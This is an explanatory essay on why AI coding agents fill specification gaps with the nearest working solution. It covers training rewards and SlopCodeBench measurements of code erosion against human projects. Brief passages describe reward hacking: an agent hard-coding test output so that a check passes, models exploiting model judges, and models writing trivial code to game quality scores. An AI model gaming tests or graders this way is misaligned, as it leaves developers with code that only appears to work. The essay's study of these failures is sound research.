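# Specification gaps in AI coding: why agents take the shortest path to a goal, and what it does to software architecture

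## What a coding agent is told and what it has to decide

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it judges a programming task finished. Developers give it whole tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, in ordinary language. Earlier assistants only suggested the next few lines of code. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are widely used coding agents.

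A coding agent's specification is everything it receives about what to build, including prompts, documents, interface descriptions and tests. It almost never settles every decision the software requires. Each decision it leaves open is a specification gap, which the agent has to fill because the code must do something. Some of these decisions concern architecture, meaning how a system divides into parts and which parts may depend on which. A bad architectural decision can go unnoticed for months and then slow down every later change.

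Agents are now common enough for this to matter beyond a few enthusiastic teams. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched 128,018 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub for traces of agents, such as instruction files written for them or their names on commits (saved sets of changes). It estimated that 22.20% of the projects had adopted agents as of 21 February 2026, with a high estimate of 28.66%. The same group's estimate for mid-October 2025, in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), was 15 to 19%.

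Adoption is much higher in newer projects. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) studied 12,794 projects created after late August 2025. They estimate that 72 to 76% of these had adopted coding agents by early April 2026, compared with 26 to 33% of older projects. The sample covers only projects with at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and the team acknowledges that young projects may well have reached that size with an agent's help. The count also misses agents that leave no trace. Commits with no sign of an agent added a median of 29 lines in the new projects and 10 in the older ones. The team finds this increase implausible for people typing and interprets it as hidden agent work. The count also includes projects where an agent wrote very little code, since a single instruction file is enough to qualify.

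### The loop

A program around the model sends it the task description. The model replies with text, which may include requests to use tools, such as to open a file, replace lines or run the tests. The program carries out these requests, sometimes after asking the user's permission, adds the results to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. In Codex, this cycle repeats until the model's reply contains no tool request and is instead a message to the user, which may be a report or a question (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

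Nothing in this basic loop checks the work independently. According to Anthropic's *Best practices*, Claude "stops when the work looks done", and without a check that it can run, it can judge the work only by how it looks. In the like button example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns something it believes works. A user can add an independent check by stating a finishing condition. A separate model tests the condition each time the agent tries to stop, and sends it back to work until the condition holds or the allowed number of turns runs out. A count of passing tests makes a good condition, and so would a rule that page code never accesses the database directly, although somebody has to think of that rule first.

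According to Bolin, the input to Codex's loop includes general instructions for the model, descriptions of the tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, any standing instructions saved by the user or project, the current folder, and finally the user's message. One of Bolin's sample messages is a single line asking for an architecture diagram. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code can also open any file in the project and look through recent commits, but each new session starts without the earlier conversations.

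So an agent can find out a great deal about what the code is, but why it is that way and what the team means to build next may not be in any file. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) describes an agent as a newcomer at the start of every session. Human newcomers learn what isn't written down over weeks, by reading code and talking to colleagues. Anthropic's guide nonetheless advises users to "delegate, don't dictate", which means giving Claude context and direction and then trusting it with the details. That is sensible advice about which files to read and which commands to run, but some of the details are design decisions.

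### Requirements a test can see, and requirements it can't

A functional requirement states what the software must do. A test can usually check it from outside, for example by pressing a button and checking the result. A structural requirement is a rule about how developers must build the code, such as which parts may call which others. In a typical example from Ghimire and Damian, only the database folder may import the database library. A program can break this rule and still meet all its functional requirements.

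Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compares two designs for a small indexing program. The program takes lines of text, rotates each line word by word, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. In the conventional design, each processing step is a module, and the modules share the same stored tables. In the other, each module hides one decision that is likely to change, so only the storage module depends on how the program stores lines. Both designs work, and Parnas notes that they could even be identical once assembled into a running program, in which case no test of the output could distinguish them. But changing how the program packs characters into memory requires edits to every module in the conventional design and only one in the other.

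In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, Cunningham (1992) compared shipping first-draft code to going into debt. The code may work and satisfy the customer, but every minute later spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest. Cunningham did not object to a little debt, which speeds development as long as it is promptly repaid with a rewrite. Programmers now use "technical debt" for the extra future work that a design shortcut causes.

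The standard terms for how a whole system's architecture degrades over the years come from *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture* (Perry and Wolf, 1992). Architectural erosion results from violating the architecture, which the paper compares to knocking out a load-bearing wall. Architectural drift results from insensitivity to the architecture. The system loses its clarity of form even if nobody breaks a rule, and once people can no longer see the form, they violate it more easily. An agent with no record of the intended design could contribute to both erosion and drift.

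### One download button

Take a web shop and the request "let customers download their orders as a CSV file". (CSV, for comma-separated values, is a plain-text table that any spreadsheet can open.) Most people would call that a clear request. It leaves at least these decisions open:

- Where the database query lives. It could sit in the web handler, the code that answers this one web address, or in a part of the system that other features can call.
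- Who may download what. If a company account has five users, does each of them see the others' orders?
- Which orders count: cancelled, refunded, unpaid?
- One row per order, or one per item.
- The columns, and whether customers may build their own scripts on the column names.
- Dates, time zones, currencies and tax.
- What to do for an account with 300,000 orders. The shop could build the file in memory, send it piece by piece, or prepare it in the background and email a link.
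- Whether a later format, such as PDF, can reuse any of this.
- Product names that begin with an equals sign, which a spreadsheet may treat as a formula.
- Whether the shop logs who exported personal data, and when.

A customer would notice some of these within a day. No customer will ever notice where the query lives.

An agent could finish the job with something like this, in Python:

```python
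@app.get("/orders/download")
@login_required
def download_orders():
    rows = db.execute(
        "SELECT id, placed_at, total_cents FROM orders "
        "WHERE customer_id = ? AND status != 'draft'",
        (current_user.id,),
    )
    lines = ["Order,Date,Total"]
    for r in rows:
        lines.append(f"{r.id},{r.placed_at:%d/%m/%Y},{r.total_cents / 100:.2f}")
    return Response("\n".join(lines), mimetype="text/csv")
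```

The developer logs in as a test customer with a dozen orders, clicks the button, and a tidy spreadsheet opens. The demonstration passes, and so would a test that compares the file with the expected text. These few lines of code settle most of the list above in reasonable ways. They export only the customer's own orders, leave out drafts, write one row per order, put the day first in dates, omit the currency, and hold the whole file in memory.

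A month later someone asks for the same list as a PDF. The existing code has no separate function that returns a customer's orders, only a handler that returns them as CSV text. The quick way is to copy the handler, keep the query and change the last few lines. Anthropic notes that Claude follows the patterns already in a codebase, which is usually what a team wants. Here, that habit makes the first handler the template for the next.

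Then the support staff want an administrator's export that works for any customer. The existing query filters on the logged-in user, so an administrator would get only their own orders, probably none. The agent can either write a third copy of the code that takes the customer's number from the web address, or add a branch for administrators to the customer handler. If it adds the branch, a mistake in the condition can show a customer someone else's orders.

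Suppose the shop decides that exports should leave out cancelled orders. With three copies of the query, all three have to change. If a developer or an agent changes only two, the CSV and the PDF list different orders, and the tests for the forgotten export still pass because they check for the old rule.

An alternative design follows Parnas's criterion. A single function takes a requester and a customer and returns the orders the requester may see. A small writer for each format turns that list into CSV or PDF, and the handlers only connect the two. Adding the PDF export then means adding a writer, adding the administrator's export means changing a permission rule, and the rule about cancelled orders stays in one place.

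It also takes more decisions on the first day, and most of that effort is wasted if nobody ever asks for a second export, so the short handler is hard to fault on its own. By Cunningham's standard, it is acceptable technical debt as long as whoever adds the PDF export restructures the code instead of copying the handler, which is where the damage starts.

### The shortest path to "done"

The shortest-path tendency is a coding agent's habit of filling specification gaps with whatever reaches visible success through the fewest decisions and the least immediate rework. The wording comes from the post *Agent Skills*, where the engineer Addy Osmani (2026) wrote that any coding agent will by default "take the shortest path to 'done.'" Osmani mainly objects that the agent skips steps, writing the feature without asking for a specification, writing a test first or considering what a reviewer will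 see. Osmani's explanation is that the reward signal is for completing the task, not for the work around it. Osmani spent over 14 years at Google and now works on Claude Code at Anthropic, so this is an informed opinion, but the post contains no measurements and introduces Osmani's own set of instructions for fixing the problem.

In an interview with Venners (2004), *The Simplest Thing that Could Possibly Work*, Cunningham praised simplicity as "the shortest path to a solution". In his account, programmers put in what they think is the shortest solution, discover that the problem is different from what they thought, rewrite the code, and then rewrite it again. Copying the CSV handler follows his advice to start with the shortest solution but leaves out the rewriting.

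An agent that takes the shortest path makes few decisions, but it may still write a lot of code. Three near-identical handlers can run longer than one shared function with two writers, yet copying them takes hardly any decisions. Agents often write too much, and Ghimire and Damian, reviewing earlier work, cite a finding that more capable models tend to produce more bloated and more coupled code. Osmani's own post describes an agent that decides that fixing one bug requires modernizing three unrelated files, which the post's shortest-path slogan does not explain well.

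The tendency also differs from cheating a test. A cheating agent might return the test customer's dozen orders as fixed text, so that the check passes even though the feature does not exist. The handler above does what the request asked for. Hidden tests, which graders run and the agent cannot see, would therefore expose the fixed text, but the handler would pass them.

Applied to design, Osmani's complaint bundles three claims, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

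1. **Agents fill gaps silently.** Osmani calls wrong assumptions held silently the most common failure mode. The loop does not force this. As Bolin notes, the message that ends a turn may be a question, and Anthropic lists asking the user questions among Claude Code's tools. Whether agents actually ask is something researchers can count.

2. **They fill gaps with locally cheap choices.** Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) contains a rival description. At an unknown, Claude acts on its best guess of what the user wants, and a vague prompt often gets choices based on industry best practice that may not fit the task. For a shop with forty customers that could mean a background queue and emailed links that nobody needed. Cheap choices would leave too little structure and conventional ones may leave too much, so evidence that agents design badly is not automatically evidence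 for the shortest path.

3. **Better specification or review corrects this.** An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that teams used to discover missing requirements through friction: a reviewer noticed an edge case, or a tester found the path nobody had described. An agent can now build a plausible system before anyone has agreed what it should mean. If that is the problem, then writing decisions down beforehand or examining the design afterwards ought to help. The same essay warns that more text is not always safer, because the model may no longer be able to tell a live requirement from a stale note. Anthropic's field guide adds that overly specific instructions can hold Claude to a plan when it should have changed course. A page of specification might fix what fifty pages would make worse.

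## Theoretical reasons why an incomplete goal yields the nearest working solution

Many different programs can meet the same specification. For the web shop's download button, these include the short handler, the design with one shared function and a writer for each format, and many others. Only a few match the design the team would choose if asked, and neither the request nor a test that compares the downloaded file with the expected text gives the agent a reason to prefer those few. The computer scientist Peter Naur made the same point about human programmers in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). They can usually make a given change in many ways, "all correct" if judged only by the program's behavior, but some extend the existing design and others are patches stuck onto it.

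Suppose a request leaves ten decisions open, and the agent guesses each one as the team intended with probability 0.9. If the guesses are independent, the agent matches the intended design on all ten with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. At 0.8 per decision, the probability falls to $0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$. If the team settles five of the ten decisions beforehand, the probability at 0.9 per decision rises from 0.35 to $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$.

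Treating the guesses as independent is a simplification. An agent that puts the database query in the web handler will probably put the permission check there too, so one wrong guess makes another more likely. All ten guesses would match 90% of the time if they were always right or wrong together, and never if every attempt contained exactly one error. The average is one wrong guess in ten however the errors are correlated (two in ten at 0.8). That average may matter less than which guess is wrong, since a wrong permission rule does far more harm than a wrong date format.

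The probability also varies a lot between decisions. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, wrote prompts that each stated half of a task's requirements, and checked how often three language models met the other half anyway. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for format requirements and 22.9% for conditional ones, which apply only in certain situations. The tasks were explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products, and the models are now old, so I would not expect the percentages to carry over to current coding agents, though the ordering might. In the shop, the column layout is a matter of format, while the account with 300,000 orders is a condition that never comes up in a demonstration.

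So an agent will often miss the intended design. Nothing in the argument so far implies that it will miss in the cheap direction.

### Two precedents from machine learning

The same problem occurs in machine learning. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a problem underspecified when it has "many distinct solutions that solve the problem equivalently", like a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. A training procedure that responds only to test scores then returns an arbitrary one of the high-scoring models. The team retrained models for tasks such as medical imaging, changing only incidental details like the random seed. Test scores stayed about the same, but the models behaved differently on stress tests.

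*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes how networks tend to learn easy solutions. In one example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. It could classify both the training and the test pictures by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by position, since the stars always appear in the top right or bottom left. The network learned position, and it failed once the stars and moons moved. The paper compares this with the principle of least effort in linguistics, which explains why speakers shorten "airplane" to "plane". How easy a solution is for a network depends on the network's architecture, training data, training goal and optimization method, not only on the solution's length.

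If an agent's choices were arbitrary, ten runs of the same request would produce many different designs. If agents favor choices that take the least work, most of the ten runs would put the query in the handler. Widely varied designs would therefore be evidence against the shortest-path tendency, even if every design were bad. Both papers study models that classify or predict, so they provide an analogy for coding agents, not direct evidence. A preference for the least work would also need a cause, and there are four plausible ones.

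### Typical code

A language model learns mostly by predicting text, including a great deal of public code, so it may fill a gap in the specification with whatever code usually appears there. Tutorials put the query in the web handler to keep the example on one page. If this is the cause, the agent writes the short handler because short handlers are common, not because they take less work.

The results from Yang and colleagues fit this. The models reliably met 65.2% of the requirements from real developers' prompts even when the prompt left them out, so much of what developers write down is already default behavior. The defaults depend on the model, however. One update made OpenAI's GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce skimmable output when the prompt didn't ask for it. A team that relies on an agent's default behavior could lose it with the next release.

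When a framework's published examples have several layers, the typical answer has several layers too, even if less code would work. That would explain Anthropic's observation that vague prompts often produce industry best practice, whether or not it suits the task.

### Rewards for passing tests

After learning from text, coding models go through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard recipe as rewarding code only if it passes every test.

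*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, explains how to produce such tasks in bulk. A pipeline takes a pull request (a proposed code change submitted for review) and splits it into the fix and its tests. It restores the project to its state before the fix and checks that the tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The agent then receives a description of the problem and has to write its own fix. The team acknowledges that the description may preserve only part of the developers' real intent, which may rest on offline discussions or project conventions. The training tasks can therefore have specification gaps too.

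In a common version of this training, the model attempts each task several times, and the credit for an attempt is its reward minus the group's average reward. If 12 of 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.75, so each pass earns +0.25 and each failure −0.75. A passing attempt that uses one shared function earns the same +0.25 as one that copies the query three times. Dong, Zhao and colleagues, from the Chinese company Xiaomi and three universities, point out in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) that this gives the model no signal in favor of clean code.

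Failed attempts can push a model toward the shortest path even when all passing attempts earn equal credit. As an invented example, suppose a model writes the direct version in eight of 16 attempts, and seven pass. In the other eight it restructures the code first, and only five pass, because more edits mean more chances to break something. At +0.25 for each pass and −0.75 for each failure, the direct attempts total 7 × 0.25 − 0.75 = +1, and the restructuring attempts total 5 × 0.25 − 3 × 0.75 = −1. Training would then make restructuring rarer, even though no test examined the code's structure. If both approaches passed equally often, both totals would be zero, and the model would roughly keep its habits from public code.

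Some training setups also favor short routes directly. *ExecCritic* (2026) trains a model to write tests and halves the reward for a run that takes over eight more turns than the shortest run at the same reward level. The grading criteria in *SWE-TRACE* (2026) can include staying within a reasonable number of steps. Searching the project for an existing function takes steps, so these incentives could discourage it, although saving steps doesn't have to mean writing worse code.

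### Why structure is hard to reward

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward to a contract. Both are usually incomplete, because nobody thinks of every contingency, writing more terms takes effort, and some things are impossible to verify. The paper draws on a result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom: when only part of a job can be measured, strong incentives for that part can pull effort away from the rest. A school that pays teachers by test scores, for example, may get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving. In coding, tests measure a program's behavior well but barely measure its structure. One remedy in the economics is to weaken the incentive for the measurable part, which here would mean giving less weight to whether the code passes. Researchers have mostly looked for ways to measure quality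 instead.

According to *The Verification Horizon*, a good measure has to be practical for large-scale training, faithful to what people want, and robust when a model optimizes against it. Tests scale well and are fairly robust, but they check only a small part of what people want. A language model judge also scales well and can consider much more, but a model in training can learn to exploit it. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but there will never be enough of them. The paper acknowledges in its conclusion that current pass/fail rewards cannot distinguish fixing the root cause from using a workaround that hides the symptom.

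Measuring the share of tests passed doesn't solve this. Xu and colleagues found it an unreliable guide to patch quality, since a hundred trivial tests may cover one function and a single hard test another. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code and found that optimizing a single automated quality score also invites gaming. Some fixes satisfied a code analyzer but not reviewers, and some models learned to write trivial code, which has few flaws to count. When Kadam compared techniques at equal computing budgets, quality-oriented training clearly beat generating several versions and keeping the best one only on issue counts from the technique's own analyzer.

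Another option, which *CodeMidas* (2026) mentions among existing methods, is to reward similarity to the human developers' change. This passes on some of the humans' design but gives a lower score to equally good designs that look different.

Rubrics, or lists of weighted criteria, come closer to what a reviewer does. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), an agent reads the project, including its organization and coding style, and writes criteria for judging a patch without running any tests. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) uses a similar method and scores a patch by the weighted share of criteria it meets. Such criteria can capture structure visible in the existing code but are much less likely to capture the team's plans for it, since the agent writes them from the task description and the code as it stood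 before the change. Some rubrics don't grade the code's structure at all. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives 75% of the weight to how well the agent works: whether its actions yield useful information, advance the solution and avoid repeated errors.

Dong and colleagues used reviewer-style judgments in training at industrial scale. A grading model inspects all the attempts at a task together and scores the passing ones from 1 to 5 on five criteria:

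| Criterion | Weight | Marked down, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable approach | 30% | Workarounds that treat a symptom |
| Precision | 25% | Scattered special cases |
| Minimal changes | 20% | Unrelated refactoring, redundant helpers |
| No unintended side effects | 15% | New risks in core code |
| Consistency with the codebase | 10% | Ad hoc mechanisms |

The grader then sorts the attempts into three tiers. Suppose one passing attempt falls in each tier. The training multiplies their credits by 1, 0.85 and 0.2, then scales all three up by the same factor to keep the total unchanged. The best attempt ends up with 1.46 times the usual credit and the worst with 0.29 times.

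This seems to work, at least by the team's own criteria. On a sample of 30 tasks, Claude Opus 5 rated the resulting model's code 4.03 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.70 for a model trained using test results alone. The model also had a higher pass rate on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. At the last shared checkpoint its pass rate was 62.2%, while the comparison model's had fallen to 50.2%. But Claude Opus 5 applied the same five criteria that the training rewarded, and the team doesn't report testing whether the code was easier to change later.

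The effect this training would have in the shop is also unclear. The criteria favor reusing existing abstractions, which should discourage a third copy of the query. But they also penalize unrelated refactoring and put any attempt with an unrequested rewrite in the lowest tier, so a model could reasonably learn to leave the CSV handler alone and copy it for the PDF.

The Qwen Team had a related difficulty with whole projects, where the specification describes functions and interfaces but leaves the internal organization largely open. It used an agent to inspect the generated codebase and give an overall score, and chose between versions of this evaluator by measuring how closely their scores matched the results of existing test suites. Close agreement may mean that an evaluator predicts test results well, but it is little evidence that the evaluator detects what the tests miss.

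### Costs that arrive after the task ends

An agent's task usually ends when the feature works, and a design shortcut may add no work until somebody changes the code again. Suppose a shortcut saves two hours now and adds half an hour to each later change. After $n$ changes, the net saving is $2 - 0.5n$ hours, which falls to zero at the fourth change and becomes a loss of three hours by the tenth. At the end of the first task $n$ is zero, so the shortcut appears to save two hours.

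The extra time may grow with each change instead of staying at half an hour. If each change copies the shortcut again, the extra time could rise from half an hour for the first change to an hour for the second and an hour and a half for the third. That totals three hours, so the shortcut is already a loss at the third change. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) concludes that agents introduce maintenance problems that compound as code is reused and extended.

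Feedback from users mostly arrives too early to correct this. The Qwen Team collected conversations between senior engineers at its company and a coding assistant, and had a model label the engineers' reactions in 535,737 rounds. Execution errors accounted for 56.6% of the negative reactions and misunderstandings for 21.1%, and engineers can notice both during the session. An engineer who discovers months later that the assistant duplicated a query is unlikely to return to the original conversation to complain.

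Economists' standard answer to this kind of problem is that whoever makes the decisions the contract couldn't cover should also receive the long-run profit or loss. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe this as selling the firm to the agent. For a coding agent, the equivalent might be a reward that covers a series of changes to the same code, so that an early shortcut lowers later scores.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

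Naur's explanation, which does not involve rewards, is that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, which he calls their theory of the program. Programmers who have this theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the outside world and why it is the way it is, and can see how a new demand resembles something the program already does. Code and documents are secondary products that leave much of this out.

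His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. One group had written it, and a second wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated code, a lot of written design discussion and the original authors' personal advice. Even so, in several major cases the second group proposed patches that ignored facilities already in the compiler and would have destroyed the power and simplicity of its structure. The original authors spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without their guidance. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

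This is only an anecdote, but it shows that motivated people can damage a design even when they aren't rewarded for passing tests. It also suggests that better documents may not solve the problem, because the documentation discussed the overlooked facilities at length. Naur believed that some design knowledge cannot be written down even in principle, since no set of rules captures what makes a new demand similar to an old one. Other knowledge could be written down but hasn't been, such as the shop's plan to add a PDF export, which would fit in one sentence.

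Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate the role of unwritten knowledge with a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot knocks it over. A person hired to carry the boxes walks around the vase, even though the contract doesn't mention it, because law and custom supply implied terms. Software teams have implied terms too. An agent may have learned the general ones from public code, such as avoiding duplicate queries, but it can't have learned from that code that this shop plans to sell to companies next year.

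### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations are compatible, and a real case may involve several of them, but they lead to different expectations about which remedies should work.

| Suspected cause | Effect of supplying the missing design knowledge | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Typical code | Helps where the project departs from common practice | The same defaults in unrelated projects, whether cheap or elaborate |
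| Rewards for passing tests | Helps only partly | Agents break stated rules that no test checks |
| Costs after the task ends | Helps if it includes the changes to come | Decay over repeated changes, with little sign of trouble at first |
| Unwritten knowledge | Cures the problem, as far as anyone can write the knowledge down | Capable people who are new to the project make similar mistakes |

Written rules only partly fix the problem with test-based rewards, because they show the agent what the team wants but don't change the habits it learned in training. When an agent breaks a rule it has just read, it's probably not because it didn't know the rule. It may be following those habits, or it may have been given too many rules at once. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on stated requirements could drop by 19% as prompts stated more of them. A fair experiment would therefore give the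 agent a few relevant rules rather than the team's entire handbook.

Code decay also has more than one possible explanation. In SlopCodeBench, agents repeatedly extend their own programs. According to Kadam, instructing them to write good code improved the initial code but did not slow its decline. This could be because the harm from poor design falls outside each task, or because design knowledge is lost between changes, which is how Naur explained the compiler's decay. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving the agent a full account of the design before every change and checking whether the code still decays.

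### The case for keeping it simple

The nearest working solution is often the right one, because nobody knows what the software will need later. Naur disliked patches, but he also warned against building in flexibility for its own sake. Somebody has to design, implement, test and describe each flexible feature, and its usefulness "depends entirely on future events". Drawing on a similar idea from contract theory, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that parties sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose, expecting to renegotiate when they know more.

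Suppose a shortcut saves two hours now but adds half an hour to each later change. If there is a 60% chance that nobody touches the code again and a 40% chance of ten more changes, the expected extra time is 0.4 × 5 = 2 hours, so the shortcut only breaks even on average. Now suppose that whoever makes the first later change notices the problem and spends three hours restructuring the code, which removes all the extra work. The expected extra time falls to 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 hours, and the shortcut comes out 0.8 hours ahead. Restructuring late takes an hour longer than building the better design at the start, but waiting still saves time on average because most of the time nobody needs the better design.

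So the objection is sound if someone later notices and restructures the code, as Cunningham's programmers did. A person who wrote the CSV handler may remember it when asked for a PDF. An agent in a new session has to find the handler first, and even then may copy it. The team could start simple and still get the restructuring by adding a rule that the second use of a query requires a shared function, but that rule is itself a structural requirement that someone has to write into the specification.

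## Benchmarks in which agents build on their own designs

Starting with a simple design works only if somebody restructures the code when new requests arrive. Most coding benchmarks can't show whether agents do this, because they set one complete task, run the tests and discard the code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) instead has agents extend their own programs. Each of its 36 problems is divided into three to eight steps, called checkpoints, for a total of 196.

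At the first checkpoint, the agent receives a specification and an empty folder. At each later checkpoint, it receives new requirements and the folder as it left it, but not the earlier conversation. It can recover its earlier design reasoning only from the code or notes in the folder. The agent's code is not replaced with a reference solution between checkpoints, so a bad early choice stays until the agent fixes it.

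The specifications describe only externally visible behavior, such as the commands a user types and the output that should appear. They name no functions, classes or modules. Almost every architectural decision is therefore a deliberate specification gap, so the results can't show what agents would do with a specification that prescribed the structure. The tests are also hidden. The main trials used minimal instructions: implement a program that fully solves the specification, followed by "That is all you need to do."

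The team wrote the problems by hand and dropped any that strong agents could solve in one go, so the solve rates are a poor guide to how often agents fail at everyday work. Changes in the code between checkpoints are more informative.

### From one language to six

One of the problems asks for a command-line tool that searches source code. The user supplies a folder and a file of search rules, and the tool prints one line for each match. The requirements arrive in five checkpoints:

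1. Search Python files for exact text or for regular expressions, a standard notation for text patterns.
2. Search JavaScript and C++ files too, and let each rule name the languages it applies to.
3. Match the structure of code as well as its text. A pattern may contain placeholders such as `$X`, and if a placeholder appears twice, both places must hold the same text.
4. Add rules that select parts of the code, and automatic fixes for what the tool finds.
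5. Add Go, Rust and Java.

A tool that assumes Python everywhere works at checkpoint 1. At checkpoint 2, the agent can support the new languages by adding a few conditions or by moving everything language-specific behind a common interface, and either approach works. The choice matters more at checkpoint 3, where matching structure requires parsing each language. By checkpoint 5, the agent only has to add three entries if it built the common interface, but if it scattered language checks through the tool, it has to edit the code wherever they appear.

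In one agent's solution, the function `find_matches_in_file()` had reached 117 lines by the last checkpoint and contained nearly all of the program's decision logic. It looped over the rules, branched on the kind of rule, then branched again on where the matches came from.

### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues wanted to measure this kind of build-up separately from correctness. They start from cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which equals its number of branches plus one. Each function then gets a complexity mass:

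$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)}$$

Here CC is the cyclomatic complexity and SLOC is the number of lines of source code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10:

$$\text{Erosion} = \frac{\sum_{f:\ \text{CC}(f) > 10} \text{mass}(f)}{\sum_{f} \text{mass}(f)}$$

Suppose a program has three functions with complexities of 16, 4 and 5 and lengths of 100, 25 and 16 lines. Their masses are 16 × 10 = 160, 4 × 5 = 20 and 5 × 4 = 20. Only the large function exceeds the threshold, so erosion is 160/200 = 0.8.

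If the large function is now split into four functions of complexity 4 and 25 lines each, every function has a mass of 20, none exceeds the threshold, and erosion falls to 0. (A split that kept every branch would leave three of the four at complexity 5, and erosion would still be 0.) The program has become easier to read if the four pieces are separate ideas with good names, but erosion also falls to 0 if the agent simply cut the function every 25 lines, which forces a reader to jump between four places to follow one thought.

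Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or that match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once:

$$\text{Verbosity} = \frac{|\text{flagged lines} \cup \text{duplicated lines}|}{\text{all lines}}$$

A line that is both flagged and duplicated counts once. If a 200-line program has 50 flagged lines and 40 duplicated lines, and 10 lines are both, its verbosity is (50 + 40 − 10)/200 = 0.4.

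In the web shop, copying the CSV handler to make a PDF export would raise verbosity, but erosion would stay at 0 because each copy has few branches. Both scores measure the tidiness of code more than its architecture. Neither includes dependencies between parts of a program, so neither would reflect the fact that the database query sits in the web handler.

### What happened as the programs grew

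A checkpoint counts as strictly solved only if the program passes every test for it and every test from the checkpoints before it. The best of the 15 models, OpenAI's GPT 5.5, strictly solved 14.8% of the checkpoints, or 29 of 196. No model solved a whole problem. Leaving out the tests from earlier checkpoints raises GPT 5.5's rate to 28.1%. On the core tests alone, which cover behavior that the specification states or shows, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 67.3%.

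Much of the difference between 67% and 15% may have little to do with design. One early bug can make the agent fail the strict measure at every later checkpoint. The hidden tests also cover edge cases that the agent has to infer because the specification omits them. These omissions are specification gaps in the functional requirements.

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average program started with 3.6 functions of complexity 10 or more and finished with 23.7, and the complexity of its worst function rose from 27.5 to 69.0. Larger programs naturally have more large functions, but erosion is a share, so program growth alone would not raise it.

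In Claude Opus 4.7's solution to a problem called forge, for example, the `main()` function grew from 38 lines and a complexity of 13 at the first checkpoint to 240 lines and a complexity of 92 at the eighth. The first version used a standard Python library to read the command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, the agent had replaced the library with its own loop, which had two almost identical branches for each of seven options, one for the form `--role admin` and one for `--role=admin`. Copying a pair of branches takes little thought, which fits the shortest-path tendency, but that tendency doesn't explain why the agent dropped the library, which handles both forms itself and would normally have needed only one line for a new option.

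### The comparison with human projects

To test whether this happens to software in general, Orlanski and colleagues computed the same measures for 473 open-source Python projects, sampling up to 30 commits from each.

| | Human projects | Agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Average verbosity | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Erosion added per checkpoint | 0.0053 | 0.0264 |
| Verbosity added per checkpoint | 0.0022 | 0.0144 |
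| Share in which erosion rose | 53% | 77% |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 68% | 75.5% |

Human code decays too, and its verbosity rises almost as often as that of agent code. The bigger difference is in how degraded the code is, and most of that gap is probably there from the first version. The problems have 5.4 checkpoints on average, so a typical program is extended 4.4 times. Each extension adds 0.0264 to erosion, for a total of about 0.12. For erosion to average 0.68 over a run, the first version must already be at roughly 0.62, nearly double the human figure. This high starting point suggests that the problem comes at least partly from how agents write code in the first place, and not only from the costs of poor design arriving after the task ends.

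The comparison has weaknesses. The human projects are older and larger, they survived long enough to be included, and people could review the changes. The speed comparison is especially weak because an agent's checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small program, while a human "checkpoint" is a sampled commit in a project that may have two million lines. One commit can hardly change a share measured across that much code.

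Review doesn't obviously explain the gap in level, though. Projects with fewer than 100 stars on GitHub average 0.33 for erosion, and those with at least 10,000 stars average 0.37. If review kept erosion down, the popular projects should score lower, since they presumably get more of it. SciPy, a widely used scientific library, scores 0.44, so even respected software can score fairly high.

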